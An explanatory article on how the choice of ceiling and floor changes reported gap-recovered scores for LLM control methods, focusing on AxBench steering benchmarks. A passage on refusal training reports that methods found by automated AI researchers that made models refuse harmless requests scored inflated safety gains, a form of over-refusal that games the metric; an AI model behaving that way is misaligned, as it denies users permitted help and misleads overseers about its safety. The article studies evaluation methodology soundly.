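# What should serve as the performance ceiling when benchmarking model control techniques

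## Ceilings, floors and the methods they measure

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A control method is any technique for changing the model's behavior after that main training, such as giving it an instruction, training it further on chosen examples, or altering its internal state while it runs. Researchers test a control method by scoring the model with and without it, then comparing the score with a reference. The reference may be another method's score or the best score they think is achievable, and the choice can decide whether the method looks successful.

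The same method applied to the same model gets a different score depending on the ceiling. For example, if the untouched model scores 0.2 on a test of the wanted behaviour, the method raises that to 0.5, and the best known prompt reaches 0.6, then the method has covered 0.3 of the 0.4 distance, or 75%. If the ceiling is instead a fine-tuned model that scores 0.8, the figure drops to 50%. Against a perfect score of 1.0, it is 37.5%.

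The 0.2 here is the *floor*, the score from which improvement counts: usually that of the untouched model, sometimes what guessing would earn. The 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 is the *ceiling*, a reference that researchers treat as the best result to expect (papers also call it a skyline or an upper bound). The percentage is the *recovered share*:

recovered share = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did much to popularize the formula in AI safety with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they called it "performance gap recovered". They studied how well a weak model can supervise a strong one. Their floor was the weak supervisor's accuracy, and their ceiling was the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they added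 a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions.

Ceilings in real papers can be as far apart as those in the toy example. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) uses two ceilings to evaluate memories computed in advance, which save a model from rereading a long document. On 200 questions about clinical records, the fraction of correct answers was 0.780 for a model given the full text and 0.550 for the trained memory that served as the other ceiling. On a separately selected set of 149 questions, the scores were 0.946 and 0.651. If the floor were 0.2, a new method that scored 0.550 on the larger set would recover 100% of the gap between the floor and the trained-memory ceiling, but 60% of the gap between the floor and the full-text ceiling.

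The formula allows shares above 100%. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026), which studies student models that learn from a teacher model's judgement of the students' own attempts, defines such a value as surpassing the teacher. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) examines how this happens. In simulated household tasks, the student picked up the teacher's corrections faster than it lost the good moves that the teacher disfavoured, so for a while it benefited from both. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that a model trained on weak labels beat its counterpart trained on true labels by an average of only 0.11 points, which could be noise. But if a share above 100% holds up on repetition, the reference result was not a true ceiling, and every share computed against it overstates how close the method came to the limit.

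The recovered share also becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), the ceiling was the same model with the full worked solution in its prompt. The model solved 89.6% of 800 mathematics problems unaided, and the ceiling was only about two percentage points higher. Solving eight more or fewer problems, a change of one point, would therefore move the recovered share by about 50 percentage points.

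### How each control method acts on a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers set during training.

Prompting adds text before the request, such as an instruction or a few worked examples, without directly changing the model's weights or activations. Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes, but in the largest models a prompt with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. So prompting becomes a harder reference to beat as models grow, and a method that outperforms it on a small model may well lose to it on a larger one.

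Fine-tuning continues training on examples of the wanted behaviour, adjusting the model's weights so that it gives those examples higher probability. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, and trains only the thin ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a thin side of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a case in which LoRA trained only 37.7 million parameters for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion, and performed comparably to or slightly better than full fine-tuning. However, according to work that *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews, LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to its settings, especially the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. A careless LoRA run can therefore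 set the ceiling too low and make the method under test look better than it is.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Im and Li (2025) describe the usual method in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Researchers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, one showing the wanted behaviour and one showing its opposite, and record the activations for both at a chosen layer. The average difference is the steering vector. As the model writes, they multiply this vector by a number, the steering strength, and add the result to the activations. A small strength does little and a very large one can ruin the text, so Im and Li chose among six values from 0.5 to 3 using questions that were not in the final test. The extraction method also matters. On a multiple-choice test of refusal, the average difference reached 90% accuracy,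 while the direction in which the differences varied most reached 64%.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions to steer along without anyone deciding beforehand what they should mean. It is a small network whose first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of features, and whose second layer uses that list to approximate the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and heavy use of features, so only a few are active on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet; on average, fewer than 300 were active at once. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Someone still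 has to work out what each feature stands for after training, and a wrong label will steer the model towards something unintended. The recovered share is also used to grade SAEs themselves. *Aligned Training* (2026) replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts text, with the intact model as the ceiling and activations set to zero as the floor. That floor is very low, so a high share is less impressive than it sounds.

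Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove something from it. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing the influence of particular data, which matters for copyright, from removing a capability, which matters more for safety. The two differ because a model that never saw a certain chemistry text may still have learned the chemistry from other sources. Many unlearning methods fine-tune the model to make the original answers less probable on a forget set (the data whose influence should be removed) while trying to preserve behaviour on a retain set (the data whose influence should stay). The usual gold standard for removing data influence is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so benchmarks such as TOFU use small invented data sets to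 avoid that expense.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or show it two answers and train it towards the preferred one. They also mix in harmless requests so that it keeps answering those. They need this mixture because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, saw this happen when they had AI agents search for training methods. In a search scored on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that failed a check against over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed.

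### What researchers compare the score with

The most practical reference is a method that a developer could already use instead of the new one. For steering, this is generally a prompt or a fine-tuned model, and the benchmark AxBench uses both. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs and three other ways of reading and editing activations with plain prompting, using 210 open-ended prompts. The edits often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting. Without that comparison, readers would have learned only that the edits moved the output in the intended direction, which is of little use in choosing a method.

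An oracle has information or resources that the tested method lacks, such as the true labels used by Burns and colleagues, a worked solution in the prompt, or a full retraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), the researchers filtered a weak model's solutions using the correct final answers, which a real method can't use in that setting, and trained a strong model on the rest. With Llama 2 7B as the weak model, the strong model scored 42.38 when trained on all the solutions, 53.68 with the paper's own method and 54.21 with the oracle. The method therefore recovered about 96% of the oracle's gain over training on all the solutions. That percentage is specific to this pipeline, because an oracle is itself a trained or prompted model, and somebody else might make better use of the same answers.

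When researchers have no rival method or oracle to compare against, they often use the end of the scoring scale as the ceiling. Chen and colleagues did so for their main measure, which Anthropic describes as the share of the safety gap closed towards a theoretical perfect score. In one experiment a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after the company's full alignment training, scored 72%. If the released model were the ceiling, the 65% would become roughly 90%. This figure is approximate because the score combines ten kinds of failure. Using the end of the scale avoids the risk of a badly tuned ceiling, but a perfect score may be out of reach or too easy to achieve. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models flatter users, found that in one category the models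 challenged the user as desired 100% of the time before any intervention. The floor and ceiling are then equal, so the recovered share is undefined.

The floor is the score from random guessing. On a question with four options that is 25%, so a model that moves from 25% to 40% has learned something, even though 40% looks like failure. In unlearning, the guessing score is the target, because it is what a model that knows nothing about the subject would get. Researchers should measure the floor where they cannot calculate it. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) describes an agent trained to play computer-generated video games that scored 5.1 times chance on new levels when it drew its moves at random from its learned probabilities, but below chance when it always took its most probable move. Without the random floor, a report would have shown that the two scores differed,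 but not that one was worse than random play.

### Three questions behind one percentage

People who read that a method "recovers 75% of the gap" may want to know whether the method beats what they already use, how far it falls short of what is possible, or whether it is safe enough to rely on. They can seldom answer more than one of these questions from the percentage.

To compare a method with current practice, it is enough to give the difference between its score and that of a well-made rival. In the toy example, the method "recovered 75%" but scored 0.5, below the prompt's 0.6. The choice of rival also matters. Anthropic reports that on deception, its AI agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Even this second comparison favours the agents, because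 they made more than 150 attempts while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Such unequal tuning is common.

The distance from the best possible score is harder to measure because nobody observes that limit. A rival method's measured score gives only a lower bound. If a prompt reached 0.6, then 0.6 is attainable, measurement error aside, but 0.9 might be too. The end of the scale is an upper bound, since no score can exceed it, though perhaps none can reach it. In the toy example, the true share of the possible improvement must therefore lie between 37.5% and 75%, and reporting both figures is more honest than picking one. An oracle can narrow the range, but its score may be above the limit if its extra information lets it do what no ordinary method could, or below the limit if its makers trained it badly. In a week-long search on the open model GLM-4-32B, Chen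 and colleagues' best acceptable method scored 21.61 out of 100 on a combined measure of ten failures, which they describe as the place where the search stopped, "not a demonstrated limit".

Whether a method is good enough for safety depends on the harm that remains, which a relative score can hide. Suppose an untouched model complies with 40% of harmful requests, the best prompt reduces this to 10%, and a new method reduces it to 12%. The new method recovers 93% of the gap, but the model still complies with about one harmful request in eight. If attempts succeed independently, someone who makes ten has a 72% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A safety standard therefore has to be set separately, by judging how much failure a given use can tolerate. The over-refusal check in the GLM search used a relative standard instead. It rejected a method that scored 48.02, more than twice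 the winner's score, because the resulting model refused harmless requests more often than the untouched model did. That rule is sensible, but if the untouched model was already too cautious, a method that left it equally cautious would pass.

Even a method that reaches a share close to 100% may not work outside the test that produced it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents work on the problem of Burns and colleagues with two small models. The agents reached a share of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. When the team applied one of the agents' better ideas to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects that it drew too weak a signal from the larger model and that richer scoring methods might do better.

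## AxBench: prompting and fine-tuning as references for steering

By the end of 2024 researchers had proposed many ways of steering a language model, but they had no common test for comparing them with each other or with an ordinary prompt. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had shown that amplifying one SAE feature could change what a model talked about, but as Christopher Potts points out in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), the original work did not compare the feature with simple prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark Potts co-authored, makes such comparisons. First released in January 2025, it tested more than ten methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. It found that prompting steered best and fine-tuning came second, while SAEs were not competitive.

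### The task and its score

The task is to make a model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. If the concept is sailing and the instruction asks for a bread recipe, a good answer is a usable recipe that also mentions sailing.

The concepts are short labels that language models had already written for the features in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia publishes the labels. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of them for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The test instructions came from AlpacaEval, a public collection of user requests. Wu and colleagues used five to choose the steering strength and another five for the final score.

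A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives every answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2. One is for expressing the concept (c), one for following the instruction (i) and one for fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any mark is 0

If the model writes a fluent and complete bread recipe that mentions sailing only in passing, its marks are 1, 2 and 2, and its overall score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the recipe is perfect but never mentions sailing, the marks are 0, 2 and 2, and the overall score is 0. With an ordinary average, that second answer would have scored 1.33, so an unsteered model could have earned two thirds of the maximum while ignoring the concept.

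Because the marks are whole numbers, an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The SAE average is 0.165, and any answer without a zero mark scores at least 1, so at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers must have got a zero on at least one of the three marks. Prompting averages 0.894, which means that between 11% and 55% of its answers failed in the same way.

The scores depend heavily on the judge, since a single mistaken zero makes an answer's overall score zero. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found several answers that received a zero for the concept despite matching it or coming close. They also ran a small trial in which Danish students gave some marks more generously than the judge did, but the trial showed no clear bias. If the judge wrongly fails good answers equally often for every method, all the scores shrink in proportion. The ratio between steering and prompting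 stays the same, but both look further from the perfect score of 2 than they are.

### How the steering methods work

Difference-in-means is the averaging method that Im and Li describe. Here the direction w is the average activation over the examples with the concept minus the average over those without it, and with steering strength α each activation h becomes:

h′ = h + αw

The weakness is that w contains everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the examples with the concept also tend to be about cooking, w will push the model towards cooking. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten AxBench concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The score of a method closely related to difference-in-means fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

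ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also uses a single direction, w, but learns it from the examples. The dot product of w and a token's activation h, with negative values set to zero, estimates how strongly the concept is present at that token. During training, the researchers average the highest estimates in a text, add that multiple of w to the activations, and adjust w to make the example answers more probable. A penalty keeps the other estimates small. The same direction therefore has to work for both detecting and producing the concept. When steering, they set the strength by hand, as with difference-in-means.

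LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT) edits several directions at once:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few directions at right angles to each other, and Rh is the activation's current position along them. Training sets W and b, which turn h into a new position, Wh + b. The edit moves the activation to that position and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. The size and direction of the move depend on h, so it can differ from token to token, whereas difference-in-means pushes every token the same way. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, reran LoReFT and many other methods with a setup that follows AxBench's. Their version of LoReFT uses four directions at each of four layers and acts only on the first five and last five tokens of the prompt.

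The SAE method does not train on the 144 examples. Each concept was originally the label of an SAE feature, so Wu and colleagues steer with that feature's direction.

### How the references were made

For the prompting reference, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a short text for each concept, telling Gemma to include the concept, and put this text before each test instruction. Prompting had no strength to tune, and they did not search for better wording. The prompting score therefore reflects a small model's first draft, and a more careful prompt might do better. Wording does seem to matter. On the 2B model, Yang and colleagues found that a prompt written for the concept by a language model raised the concept mark by 0.96, compared with 0.77 for a fixed sentence with the concept filled in.

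Prompting's high score doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4o-mini having both written the prompts and judged the answers. The model could have interpreted an obscure label in its own way, written a prompt to match, and then given high scores to answers that fit that interpretation. But when Xenos and colleagues used a fixed instruction and a different judge on 50 of the concepts, prompting still scored 1.03 on the 9B model, close to its original 1.07.

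Jørgensen and Hansen raise a different objection, that prompting can seem an unfair reference because developers trained the model to follow instructions. But excluding the best available tool for that reason would be odd if the goal is to get a model to talk about sailing.

 

The objection has more force if the aim is to learn how the model represents concepts, because prompting reveals nothing about that. Prompts also provide no way to strengthen an effect gradually, as Yang and colleagues note. And although Wu and colleagues introduce steering as a tool for safety, their concepts are mostly harmless topics that the model is unlikely to resist, so prompting's success on them is weak evidence about cases where a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions.

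For each concept, the fine-tuned references learned only from the 72 examples that contained it. A language model wrote the answers in these examples after being told to include the concept, so the fine-tuned models learned to imitate a prompted model. Its instructions, which Yang and colleagues reprint, were to write answers that relate to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Some of the training answers may therefore have been poor by the judge's standard. Scoring them with the same judge would show how much of fine-tuning's shortfall comes from its training data. ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means used the same kind of data, so they share this problem.

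Wu and colleagues ran three kinds of fine-tuning, which differ greatly in how many parameters they train. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a separate model for each concept. This takes a lot of resources, so they ran it on only 20 concepts and only on the 2B model. LoRA trains far fewer parameters, about 70,000 for a model with more than 2 billion under the settings in Yang and colleagues' rerun. LoReFT changes activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues list it as a steering method.

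### One score against several ceilings

The table gives each method's average score and expresses it as a share of three possible ceilings, with a floor of zero.

| Method | Average score | Share of prompting | Share of LoRA | Share of the maximum (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 100% | 145% | 45% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 83% | 120% | 37% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | 0.676 | 76% | 110% | 34% |
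| LoRA | 0.615 | 69% | 100% | 31% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 61% | 88% | 27% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 27% | 39% | 12% |
| SAE | 0.165 | 18% | 27% | 8% |

ReFT-r1 reaches 88% of LoRA's score, 61% of prompting's and 27% of the maximum. The first figure alone would suggest that a single learned direction can do nearly everything that fine-tuning can. Fine-tuning doesn't provide a single ceiling either, because ReFT-r1 reaches only 80% of full fine-tuning's score and 73% of LoReFT's. Of the three fine-tuning methods, LoRA is the hardest to defend as a ceiling, because three other methods in the same table beat it. LoRA's score is still useful for the narrower question of whether ReFT-r1 can replace LoRA as Wu and colleagues configured it.

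The gap between steering and prompting also depends on how LoReFT is classified. If it counts as fine-tuning, the best steering method in the table is ReFT-r1, which trails prompting by 0.351. If it counts as steering, LoReFT is the best steering method, trailing prompting by 0.153 and beating both methods that change the model's weights.

These shares are calculated as if an untouched model scored zero, but it may score higher because some answers touch on the concept by chance. On their 50 AxBench concepts, Xenos and colleagues found that three untouched models averaged from 0.15 to 0.17. Subtracting a floor of 0.16 from every score would lower ReFT-r1's share of prompting from 61% to 52%, difference-in-means' from 27% to 11%, and the SAE's from 18% to less than 1%. That floor comes from a different judge and a smaller set of concepts, so it may not apply to the original scores. Still,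 the SAEs in AxBench may have achieved almost nothing, despite their 18% share. Running the original judge on answers from the untouched Gemma models would settle the question with little work.

### What the averages hide

AxBench's average over four settings is less useful for comparing prompting with LoReFT, because the gap between them differs by model size. On the 2B model they are nearly tied, with prompting averaging about 0.715 and LoReFT about 0.712. On the 9B model, prompting averages about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77. Prompting's overall lead of 0.153 therefore comes almost entirely from the 9B model.

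AxBench has no full fine-tuning results for the 9B model, so the method's score of 0.676 is an average over the 2B settings alone. The table gives this as 76% of prompting's average over both models, but it is 95% of prompting's average on the 2B model. The remaining difference could easily be chance, since 20 concepts with five test instructions each give only 100 answers per setting. The finding that prompting beats fine-tuning therefore depends on the 9B results, where Wu and colleagues used only LoRA and LoReFT for fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning might also have scored below prompting there, but the benchmark doesn't show whether it would.

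The leaderboard for Stanford NLP's *AxBench* gives the scores for each setting, and they show how much the ceiling itself moves.

| Setting | Prompting | ReFT-r1 | ReFT-r1 as share of prompting | Difference-in-means | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.633 | 91% | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 70% | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.630 | 59% | 0.322 | 0.191 |
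| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.401 | 37% | 0.158 | 0.140 |

Prompting does not act at a particular layer, but its score varies slightly between layers of the same model because each layer has its own SAE and therefore its own list of concepts.

ReFT-r1's score ranges from 91% to 37% of prompting's, so the 61% in the first table is far from both ends. Within each model, ReFT-r1 does worse at the later layer, which reflects where the steering is applied. From the smaller model to the larger, ReFT-r1's score at its better layer hardly changes (0.633 and 0.630), while prompting's score rises by half. ReFT-r1 therefore looks much worse on the larger model mainly because prompting improved. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that prompting becomes more competitive as models grow. Both Gemma models are small by 2026 standards, so the 9B result is probably the better guide to how steering would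 compare with prompting on a current model.

Missing settings can also make a steering method look better relative to prompting. HyperSteer, a later entry that uses a second network to generate steering vectors, has the highest average on the leaderboard, 0.917, compared with 0.894 for prompting. But its average covers only two settings, layer 20 of each model. Prompting averages 0.903 on those settings, which reduces HyperSteer's lead from 0.023 to 0.014.

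### What follows for sparse autoencoders

The paper's subtitle is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", which is true of some simple baselines but not all. Prompting, which most developers would try first, beats the SAEs by a wide margin in all four settings. Difference-in-means also beats them in all four, but only by 0.027 and 0.018 at the later layers. Other simple methods did worse than the SAEs. Steering along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, averaged 0.105, and a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell the two sets of examples apart, averaged 0.098.

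How much this counts against SAEs depends on the feature labels. A feature can fail in AxBench because its direction steers badly, or because it steers well towards something other than its label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically written labels may be inaccurate. If every mislabelled feature scored zero, about 73% of the labels would have to be wrong for the correctly labelled features to match LoRA's 0.615. That is a high rate, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

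Wu and colleagues also selected features without using the labels, picking for each concept the feature whose activity best separated examples with the concept from those without it. The average score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This makes bad labels a less complete explanation but doesn't rule them out, because a feature that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily produce that concept in the output. The linear probe has the same problem. Jørgensen and Hansen later got SAEs close to the LoRA score by choosing and labelling features differently, though they remained below prompting. The original result is best read as an evaluation of Gemma Scope features used with their published labels, which is how most people would have used them at the time.

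The comparison also gives the methods different information. ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means get 144 labelled examples of each concept they are tested on, while the SAE was trained without examples chosen for that concept. But the list of concepts favours the SAE, since each concept was included because an SAE feature supposedly represents it. A developer who already has a concept in mind has little reason to care about the SAE's disadvantage, since labelled examples are cheap. Stanford NLP puts the cost of generating them at less than one cent per concept, while Potts estimates that the computing needed to train the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost more than $200,000.

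An SAE might still be valuable for finding concepts that nobody thought to list. AxBench cannot measure this because its list of concepts is fixed, as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) points out. That paper keeps AxBench's general approach in its steering test but takes the concepts from the features that each unsupervised method finds. It then trains difference-in-means on the same concepts, so each method has a reference matched to what it found.

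## What changed when AxBench's methods were trained and selected better

Some of AxBench's scores come from poor training runs. One of its simplest methods learns a single steering vector from the concept examples and adds it to every token. That vector scored 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model. Both scores are below the 0.15 to 0.17 that Xenos and colleagues measured for unsteered models, though they used a different judge. In May 2025, four months after AxBench came out, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.663 and 0.788 for the same kind of vector in the same two settings. Four of the paper's five authors had worked on AxBench.

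"Improved Representation Steering for Language Models" varied the steering strength during training, searched a wider range of settings, and introduced a new training objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS). It also retrained LoRA and LoReFT, so the references changed along with the steering method.

### Training on pairs of answers

AxBench's trained methods learned by making the example answers more probable. RePS also uses a plain answer to each instruction, so each of the 72 examples becomes a pair: an answer yᶜ that contains the concept and an answer y written without it. Training on a pair has two parts.

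In the first half, the vector is switched on at a random strength, and the steered model should prefer the answer with the concept. RePS measures this preference as a margin:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ) − (1 / |y|) · log p(y)

Here p is the probability that the steered model gives an answer, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length keeps a long answer from looking improbable just because it is long. The weight β⁺ is the untouched model's log-probability for the plain answer minus its log-probability for the concept answer, with a minimum of 1. The weight is therefore large when the untouched model is much less likely to give the concept answer than the plain one.

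In the second half, RePS removes the vector's direction w from the activations and asks for the opposite preference. It replaces each activation h with:

h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²) · w

The margin Δ⁻ has the same form as Δ⁺ with the two answers swapped. LoRA and LoReFT have no single direction to remove, so for them RePS uses a negative strength instead. The total loss is:

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

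If the unsteered model gives the plain answer a log-probability of −50 and the concept answer −110, β⁺ is 60. If the steered model's average log-probability per token is −1.5 for the concept answer and −1.2 for the plain one, Δ⁺ is 60 × (−1.5) + 1.2 = −88.8. For a margin this negative, −log σ(Δ⁺) is almost exactly −Δ⁺, or 88.8, so training pushes the concept answer up 60 times as hard as it pushes the plain answer down. The first half is then close to ordinary training with extra weight on unlikely answers. The contrast between the two answers matters more in the second half, where the weight is usually 1.

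This may be why RePS adds less than might be expected from its elaborate objective. For the steering vector, it beats ordinary training by 0.04 to 0.10 in the four Gemma-2 settings. The earlier jump from 0.072 to 0.663 came with the old objective.

Much of that jump probably comes from how the strength was set during training. AxBench fixed it at 1, so the vector itself had to grow long enough to affect much larger activations. Wu, Yu and colleagues drew a strength between 2 and 20 at each training step. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the strength together with the direction. With the ordinary objective, this raised the two scores again, to 0.736 and 0.821, and removed the need to choose a strength for each concept afterwards. AxBench's 0.072 was therefore not the limit of a plain trained vector, which can score about ten times as high.

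### What the search did to the references

Wu, Yu and colleagues allowed each combination of method and objective 72 training runs on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the larger Gemma-3 models. They varied the batch size, learning rate, number of passes through the data, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the intervention during training) and, for vectors, the layer. Giving each method the same number of runs is a clear improvement on comparing a tuned method with a rival's existing settings.

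Still, with about 1,000 runs, they had little computing power to judge each one, so they scored the settings on only three concepts. They used a steering vector trained with RePS to pick, from ten candidates, the three whose scores best tracked the average. This slightly favors RePS vectors.

On the 2B model, the search made LoRA a much harder reference to beat. At layer 20, its score rose from 0.641 in AxBench to 0.723 with the ordinary objective and 0.793 with RePS, so slightly more than half of the total gain came without RePS. With RePS, LoRA also outscored prompting in both 2B settings, 0.798 to 0.698 and 0.793 to 0.731.

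Those prompting scores are the original ones from AxBench. LoRA was tuned by searching over training settings and choosing among 14 strengths, while the prompt was still GPT-4o-mini's first draft. The result shows that well-tuned LoRA can beat an untuned prompt on a small model, but a search over prompts might reverse that ranking.

LoRA's new score may not be its limit either. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a larger LoRA on the same 500 concepts and scored 0.914. They tried four learning rates and chose 0.0006, about a seventieth of the lowest rate that Wu, Yu and colleagues tried for LoRA on Gemma-2. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the larger LoRA changes every layer rather than only four, but the difference suggests that the earlier search may have covered the wrong range.

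The table shows what these changes do to ReFT-r1, whose own score at this layer stays at 0.509.

| LoRA reference (2B, layer 20) | LoRA's score | ReFT-r1 as share of LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 0.641 | 79% |
| Wu, Yu and colleagues, ordinary objective | 0.723 | 70% |
| Wu, Yu and colleagues, RePS | 0.793 | 64% |
| Gröger and colleagues | 0.914 | 56% |

The last row is the least certain. Gröger and colleagues judged answers of 64 tokens instead of 128 and used different test instructions, and they warn that their scores are not leaderboard numbers. Their difference-in-means score of 0.180 matches AxBench's 0.178, but both are close to what an unsteered model gets, so the match is only weak evidence that the scales agree near 0.9.

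On the 9B model, the search did not reliably raise the reference scores. At layer 20, LoRA went from 0.602 to 0.578 with the ordinary objective and to 0.631 with RePS. LoReFT fell from 0.777 to 0.722 with the ordinary objective and to 0.757 with RePS. Since both LoReFT scores are below AxBench's published 0.777, the search did not find the method's best settings, and 0.777 remains the better reference for LoReFT here.

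The training data may also have lowered the scores of all the trained methods. AxBench took the training instructions for mathematical concepts from mathematics datasets but tested on general requests. Prompting uses no training data, so this mismatch does not affect it. Wu, Yu and colleagues found large score differences between text, code and mathematics concepts, suspected the mismatch was the cause, and corrected it for Gemma-3 but not for Gemma-2. The mismatch could therefore account for some of prompting's lead in the Gemma-2 results.

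### A ceiling below the method it should cap

The Gemma-3 results show how a reference that fails to train inflates scores expressed relative to it. On the 27B model, with 100 concepts, prompting scored 1.547, the RePS vector 1.269, LoRA 0.982 and LoReFT 0.436. The vector therefore reached 82% of prompting's score, 129% of LoRA's and 291% of LoReFT's.

LoReFT can imitate a steering vector exactly, though only on the prompt tokens it edits. In its formula, h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), setting W equal to R leaves h + Rᵀb, which adds the same vector to every edited activation. LoReFT's low score therefore doesn't show that one vector is fundamentally better. The restriction to certain prompt tokens probably doesn't explain the score, because Bao and colleagues steered another large model well with a vector on just four prompt tokens.

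The more likely explanation is in the appendix, where Wu, Yu and colleagues report that they left LoReFT out of the 27B tuning because it would have needed too many runs. They still include the 0.436 in their main results. They acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might better reveal the "performance upper bound" of LoRA and LoReFT, which means these scores are not yet ceilings. For LoRA with RePS, the best learning rate in the 27B search was the lowest of the three tried, and the usual next step in that case is to extend the search to lower values.

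They were more careful with prompting. For Gemma-3, they raised the maximum answer length from 128 to 768 tokens, the length at which prompting scored highest on average in a preliminary test. Prompting is the reference, so favouring it makes it harder to exaggerate a new method's success.

The retrained vector's results also give no sign that steering keeps falling further behind prompting as models grow. Prompting improved so much from the 2B to the 9B model in AxBench that the gap seemed likely to widen on larger models. But the RePS vector reached 83% of prompting's score on the 9B model at its better layer, 83% on the 12B and 82% on the 27B. The Gemma-3 results for the 12B and 27B models are not directly comparable with the 9B result, because those tests used different concepts and longer answers.

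### Methods that score higher than prompting

By 2026, several steering methods had exceeded AxBench's prompting score. The table compares three of them at layer 20. Trained concepts are those the method saw in training, but the test instructions were new.

| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
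| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to generate steering vectors, using about 16,000 concepts. The network slightly outperformed prompting on the training concepts but fell well behind on new ones. Prompting needs no training on any concept, so the new concepts are the fairer test of whether HyperSteer could replace prompting.

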